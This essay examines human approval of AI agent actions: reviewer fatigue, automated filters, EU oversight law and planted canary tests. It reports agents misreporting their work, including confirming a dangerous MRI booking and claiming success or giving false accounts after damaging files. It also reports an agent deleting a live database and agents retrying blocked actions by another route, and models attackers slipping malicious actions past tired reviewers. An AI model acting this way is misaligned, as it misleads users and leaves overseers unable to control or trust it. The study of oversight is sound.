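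An approval prompt can also name the exact file, recipient or amount, whereas a malware warning looks much the same on every site. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw such details approved 43% of harmful requests, while people who saw the conventional prompt approved 55%. The groups were small, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. Repetition may reduce it, because people who had answered the same dialog many times usually missed a change in its text.

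### Help from the agent and from an automated reviewer

Unlike a browser warning, an agent can explain a request or propose a safer way to do the job. But agents often fail to mention the fact that matters. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which information from one screen could make a later action harmful. In one case, an agent noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, but confirmed the booking anyway and reported success without warning the user. One model, DeepSeek-1017, behaved this way in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs at its default setting.

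The models could usually recognize these dangers when researchers asked them to judge the tasks. With extended reasoning, they recommended stopping in 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and in only 9% to 15% of harmless counterparts. Asking for a judgment during the task helped much less, reducing harmful confirmations by about 12 percentage points with extended reasoning and five without it.

Agents seem to overlook harm partly because the fact that reveals it appeared earlier in the task. They recommended stopping in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact was on the record in front of them, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier. An agent that has lost track of an earlier fact cannot include it in the approval prompt, where the user would need it to recognize a cumulative violation.

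Agents' accounts of completed actions are unreliable too. Zhong and colleagues looked at how agents reacted after damaging or leaking files. Among the reports that recorded a reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. Explanations can also make reviewers overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence. An agent's ability to explain itself should make approval more likely to succeed, but there is little evidence yet that it does.

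There is better evidence for letting an automated reviewer handle some of the decisions. Hossain and colleagues also let their monitor block actions without involving a person. Harmful actions went ahead in six of 120 attacks on one agent, down from 52, and in seven of 120 on another, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. However, both agents used small language models, and the monitor had a complete record of their actions. When the record was incomplete, blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%.

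A good filter does not guarantee that the person will catch the overreach it passes on. In Yan's second group, the automated reviewer cleared most of the required actions, so overreach made up 70% of the prompts, compared with 39% for people who saw every action. The second group still blocked no more of the overreach.

Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can mislead an agent may be able to mislead the automated reviewer in the same way. They also argue that companies' reliance on human approval is evidence that it is more dependable. None of the 21 systems they examined in April 2026 relied on a model to check each action against the user's intent. Anthropic has since made automated review the default in Claude Code, which weakens their argument from industry practice but not their argument about attacks.

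### What approval does besides catching dangers

A person who approves an agent's action also takes some responsibility for it, has a chance to learn what the agent is doing, and may help a company meet a legal duty. Browser warnings serve these purposes less because the person chose the action in the first place.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include safety components in regulated products and certain uses in fields such as education, asylum and criminal justice. An ordinary coding agent would not normally qualify, but an agent that helps assess asylum applications could. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people responsible for oversight must be able, as appropriate, to:

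- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The article requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and use, but it does not require a person to approve each action. It comes closest to that for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum.

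These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date at December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers changed the timetable partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that making reviewers aware of automation bias is enough. The Act makes the system's provider responsible for enabling this awareness, but the bias also depends on the organization that uses the system and on the individual reviewer. A violation would also be hard to prove, because often nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Awareness is an even weaker remedy for habituation, which reduces attention without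 the person noticing.

### Responsibility or blame?

Keeping approval may be reasonable even if it catches few dangers. Somebody should answer for what an agent does, and the user chose the task and had a chance to stop the action. A record of approvals also helps a company reconstruct what happened.

The opposing view is that approval shifts blame to someone who could not have judged the action. Companies may also neglect other safeguards once they have put a person in charge. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea", says Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

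The invoice example shows how an approval record can mislead. If the agent sends the raw rows to the auditor, the record will show that the user allowed it. A user with the conventional prompt wasn't told where the file's contents came from, while a user with the full log had a fair chance to notice. Their approvals would look identical unless the company also saved what each user was shown.

Companies cannot rely on reviewers to notice when they have little control. Yan's participants reported similarly high control under all three designs, including the one in which 60% of the overreach went ahead. Approval also does not keep users informed if they don't read the prompts. A list of completed actions could give them much of the same information without interrupting them.

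It is therefore fair to hold someone responsible for approving an action only when they have the facts, skill and time to judge it and the freedom to refuse it without penalty. A developer who answers hundreds of cryptic prompts under a deadline has none of these. Most of the responsibility should then fall on the people who decided how often the agent asks for approval, what it shows and how quickly the developer must finish.

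## Which approval designs does the evidence support?

Developers choose how often an agent asks for approval, what each prompt shows and what a person must do to answer. Researchers have tested few of these choices directly on agents. The best direct evidence favors prompts that explain an action's consequences. Asking less often saves time, but it does little to help a reviewer who cannot recognize a dangerous action.

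| Design | Direct test with agents? | What the evidence supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the effect, with the facts behind it | Yes | People refuse more harmful requests | Small groups, and reading takes longer |
| Asking less often | Yes | People spend less time on prompts | No gain in overreach caught |
| Approving plans or checkpoints | Partly | People finish sooner and prefer it to one check at the end | No measure of dangerous actions caught |
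| A distinct look and action for rare prompts | No | People notice more after repetition, in studies of warnings | Works only while the prompts stay rare |
| Typed confirmation | No | People notice changed text in repeated dialogs | Slow, and no help with a command they don't understand |
| A delay before answering | No | People make fewer hasty errors | Little effect on difficult judgments |
| Remembering a decision for a limited time and scope | No | Browsers repeat fewer warnings | A remembered mistake repeats itself |
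| Rotating reviewers | No | Rest restores some attention | A new reviewer knows less about the task |

### What a filter can and cannot do

The usual way to ask less often is to put a filter in front of the person. The filter lets most actions run and passes the rest on for approval. The catch rates from Anthropic's test, 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts, show how good the filter must be. The calculation needs three assumptions:

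- Dangerous actions that the filter doesn't pass on run without review.
- The reviewer sees few enough prompts to keep catching 17% of the dangerous ones.
- The filter is no more likely to pass on dangers that the reviewer would recognize than dangers the reviewer would miss.

If the filter sends the reviewer a share *s* of the dangerous actions and the reviewer catches 17% of those, the overall catch rate is *s* × 17%. Late-session review of every action catches 5%, so the two arrangements are equal when *s* is 5 ÷ 17, or about 29%. Even if the filter missed 70 of every 100 dangerous actions, filtered review would catch slightly more than late-session review of every action.

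That bar is low only because people review so poorly late in a session. Most testers saw the dangerous command earlier than that, and the overall catch rate was 13.6%. To match that rate, the filter would have to send 80% of the dangerous actions to a human reviewer.

Even a perfect filter leaves the catch rate at 17%. The next table shows what happens if the prompt also becomes easier to judge.

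| Share of dangerous actions passed on | Reviewer catches 17% | Reviewer catches 40% | Reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 12% | 18% |
| 60% | 10% | 24% | 36% |
| 90% | 15% | 36% | 54% |
| 100% | 17% | 40% | 60% |

A poor filter with a reviewer who catches 60% slightly outperforms a perfect filter with a reviewer who catches 17%. The 60% column has some empirical support, since Yan's participants refused about that share of overreach when they saw every action in plain language. But they judged travel bookings and private messages, which are easier to understand than shell commands.

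The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. Filtering makes dangerous actions a larger share of the prompts, which should help people notice them. But people may assume that the filter has already removed anything serious, and filtering did not help Yan's participants block more overreach.

A filter that can recognize danger may also be more useful if it blocks the action itself instead of asking a person to decide. Anthropic's classifier identified 89% of the dangerous commands. If it had passed those to testers who caught 17%, only about 15% of the dangerous commands would have been stopped. In auto mode, the classifier blocks an action, and the agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. However,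 Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a person has to decide just when the agent keeps proposing actions that look dangerous.

Limits on where an agent can act could replace many approval prompts without a classifier. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such a policy in a system that helps scientists run large computing jobs. The agent can edit files in the user's project folders freely, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, where it might change its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The system is a working example, but the paper does not test its safety. Such limits also need upkeep. Anthropic calls its sandbox safe but high-maintenance because someone must configure each new capability.

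### Can more review make a system less safe?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how a filter's choices affect a reviewer who tires. Turan labeled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and had a language model score their risk. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability after ℓ reviews was:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

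The reviewer catches every danger in the first *C* reviews. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity *C* of 25, the catch rate reaches 20% after 65 reviews.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangers that get through at that share | Dangers that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
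| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending a reviewer too few actions lets the filter's mistakes through, while sending too many tires the reviewer, so safety is highest somewhere in between. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the filter sent 88% of harmless actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When the filter sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it succeeded roughly 80% of the time under either policy.

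Turan did not observe this fatigue in people. The peak follows from the assumed formula, as Turan acknowledges. If reviewers never tired, showing them every action would be safest. The formula also doesn't allow for recovery after a break. Anthropic's test supports the general idea of decline but not the formula's starting point, because its testers missed most dangers even when fresh. The safest shares in the table are also no guide to ordinary work, because 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or were forbidden.

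The model also depends on someone deciding what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. People might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a filter's catch rate will partly depend on whose risk tolerance its designers used.

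### Remembering an answer

Chrome cut repeated warnings by remembering each decision for a week, but no published experiment has tested a similar time limit for agent approvals. Existing agents tend to retain too many approvals. According to Wang and colleagues, each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and there is no principled way to narrow it again. They link Replit's coding agent deleting a live database in July 2025 to overly broad settings that let it write to live systems during a development task.

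An agent could also learn rules from a person's past answers, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. A rule learned from careless approvals would let the agent keep taking actions the person had not properly considered.

Letting people write their own rules may not settle many decisions in advance, since most of the rules in Yan's third group were instructions for the assistant to ask. The group's 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to review them, while its 10 "allow" rules let 15 such actions through. Overall, the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action, mainly because its members approved so much of it when asked. The rules also did not reliably save time. Including setup, the group spent an average of 129 seconds on decisions,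 compared with 142 seconds for people who were asked about every action.

Saving a user's refusal is safer than saving an approval, because an approval that is out of date can let the agent destroy something, while an old refusal usually just delays the work. A cautious design would save an approval only for the exact command and project, let it expire, and ask again if the script behind the command changes. These limits follow from the browser research and from the way agents fail, but nobody has measured how much harm they would prevent.

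### Approving a plan

Users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that they give plans more attention. Reviewing a plan is a good time to correct a misunderstanding about the goal. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on research with developers, describes planning with an agent as a form of oversight, because agents left alone often fill gaps in their instructions wrongly.

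*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a command. For example, the user may want the agent to delete temporary files, but the agent's command names the wrong folder. The agent may also depart from the plan after the user approves it.

Checkpoints during the work are a compromise between approving a plan and approving every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time. The model weighs the time people need to confirm the work against the time they need to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. If a task has 30 steps and each has a 2% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 45%. An early mistake can spoil nearly all the work if the person checks only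 at the end, but checking every 10 steps limits the damage to 10 steps.

In an experiment with 48 people, these checkpoints reduced completion time by about 14% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the checkpoints. This is direct evidence about agents, but only for ordinary mistakes that people could repair. The experiment did not compare checkpoints with approval of every action or measure whether people stopped dangerous actions.

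An agent's maker should place a checkpoint before any irreversible step, even if a time-saving schedule would put it later. For other steps, Wu and colleagues suggest saving earlier versions so that developers can undo unwanted effects and don't have to catch every problem in advance. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. That would help with agents that respond to a blocked command by trying another way to get the same result.

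### Showing the effect

In the experiment that most directly compared prompt wording, the consequence ledger more than halved the share of harmful requests that people approved.

For Wu and colleagues, it is still a hypothesis that previews improve developers' decisions and not just their confidence. This caution is reasonable because, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an explanation can be wrong or can anchor people to the agent's view before they form their own. A preview generated by separate software, such as a list of the files a command will delete, avoids some of this risk because the agent does not write it.

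People respond when a problem is visible. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, but often missed mistakes that passed the checks. A preview can also make some dangers visible. It works well for deleting files or sending a payment, but not for a script whose effects nobody can determine without running it. Running the script first on a disposable copy of the project would be one way to see those effects.

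### Making rare prompts different

A dangerous request should look different from a routine one and require a different action from the user. The experiments on repeated dialogs support this, because such differences limited the effects of habituation, but none of those experiments involved agents.

The prompt has to stay rare, partly because people would get used to the new design and partly because it takes time. If typing the name of a database takes 15 seconds, two prompts a day take half a minute, and 100 take 25 minutes.

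A forced delay has weaker support. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, review experiments in which people searched images for rare targets. In simple searches, making people wait or letting them correct an answer could eliminate the extra misses that came from answering too fast, but neither did so in difficult searches. A delay might therefore stop a developer from pressing Enter by reflex, but would not help one who has read the command but doesn't understand it.

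Mitchell and colleagues propose more demanding friction. A reviewer could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about what the approval assumes. For example, a developer might have to name the folder they expect the agent to delete before the prompt reveals the command. Such friction is aimed at misunderstanding as well as reflexive approval, but it has not been tested on agent approvals. They also warn that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on the system.

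### Rotating reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks. Whether this helps depends on why reviewers get worse. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* contrasts people watching radar, who detect less as time passes, with doctors reading mammograms, who mostly improved. One likely reason is that a radar signal may vanish, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the doctor finishes.

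An approval prompt also stays open until someone answers it, so repetition may matter more than long hours. Breaks seemed to help in the three-week app experiment, so shorter sessions are worth trying. But under the assumptions used for the filter, even a constant supply of fresh reviewers would catch only 17% of dangerous commands. A replacement reviewer also wouldn't know what the original user had asked the agent to do.

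Having two people review the same action is not a dependable alternative. Chen and Howe cite research in which, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Two reviewers who each caught 17% would therefore probably catch less than the 31% expected if they worked independently and their misses were unrelated.

### What airports learn from planted threats

A company cannot tell from approval rates whether its reviewers are paying attention, but it can test them with planted items, as airports have long done with luggage screeners. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that screeners might go years without seeing one. This is a serious concern because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which the miss rate rose from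 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon to the scan of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports the weapon, then reveals that the image was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

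The score measures detection of planted threats, which may be easier to find than real ones. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. A screener who learns to recognize these flaws could score well and still miss real weapons.

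A testing program also needs complete records. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that some American airports failed to submit their results each year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The auditors considered the data too unreliable to show national trends.

### Do planted items improve detection?

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 planted Ts, with feedback, to 250 ordinary images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, not from the feedback, and that it depended on how often the planted targets matched the real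 ones.

Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they compared planted targets with review by two people. In simulated breast scans, the planted targets increased both hits and false alarms. Participants became more willing to report a target but not clearly better at recognizing one. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. They also describe an earlier experiment in which showing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help people find guns that appeared in 1%.

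These results suggest that planted deletions might help a developer notice real deletions but not a leaked password. Another obstacle is the number of planted prompts required. In the experiment with the letter T, planted items raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. If real dangers were extremely rare, an agent would need about one planted danger for every three ordinary prompts to reach 25%, which would add a third to the number of prompts people already struggle to read.

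### Using planted items to audit approvals

An audit needs far fewer planted items. A company could occasionally plant a dangerous command, as Anthropic did, with neither answer causing it to run. The software would reveal the test at once and then show the agent's real request. Some planted commands should involve subtle dangers, such as a file with a harmless name that contains private data. The company should also record how often people refuse harmless requests.

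A few tests give only a rough estimate of one developer's catch rate. If a developer catches three of 20 planted commands, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. Pooling results across developers gives a more precise estimate. If 50 developers each receive two tests a week, the company gets 100 results a week. A pooled catch rate of 17% would have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus seven percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 50% and to compare two prompt designs over several weeks.

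### Watching the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose that companies combine planted errors, which they call canaries, with other signs of weakening oversight. Software could detect when people:

- spend less time on each review while approving just as often, or no longer spend longer on complicated actions
- disagree with the agent less often over time
- stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

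A reviewer who misses a canary could be given a break or more training, or another reviewer could take over. The paper also suggests checking whether an agent's explanations become smoother and easier to skim as its reviewer tires. This could happen if developers train agents on users' approvals, because the agents might learn to produce whatever tired people accept.

Only the canaries test directly whether someone catches a known danger. Developers may answer faster because they have become more skilled, and disagree less because the agent has improved. In interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues found no single behavior that reliably indicated good or poor oversight. For example, long exchanges with an agent could consist of little more than "yes", "no" and requests to fix something.

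The authors raise two objections to their own proposal. Monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and an employer could later use the data to judge performance. The measures are also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people have a reason to aim for it. Developers judged on review time could leave prompts open while away from their desks, and those judged on refusals could reject harmless commands.

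Mitchell and colleagues leave open how to balance these risks. Pooling results and deleting individual records would reduce both, because nobody would have a personal score to protect or improve. A company could then no longer use a missed canary to decide that a particular person should take a break, but that loss seems acceptable while the main uncertainty is whether the prompts work for anyone.
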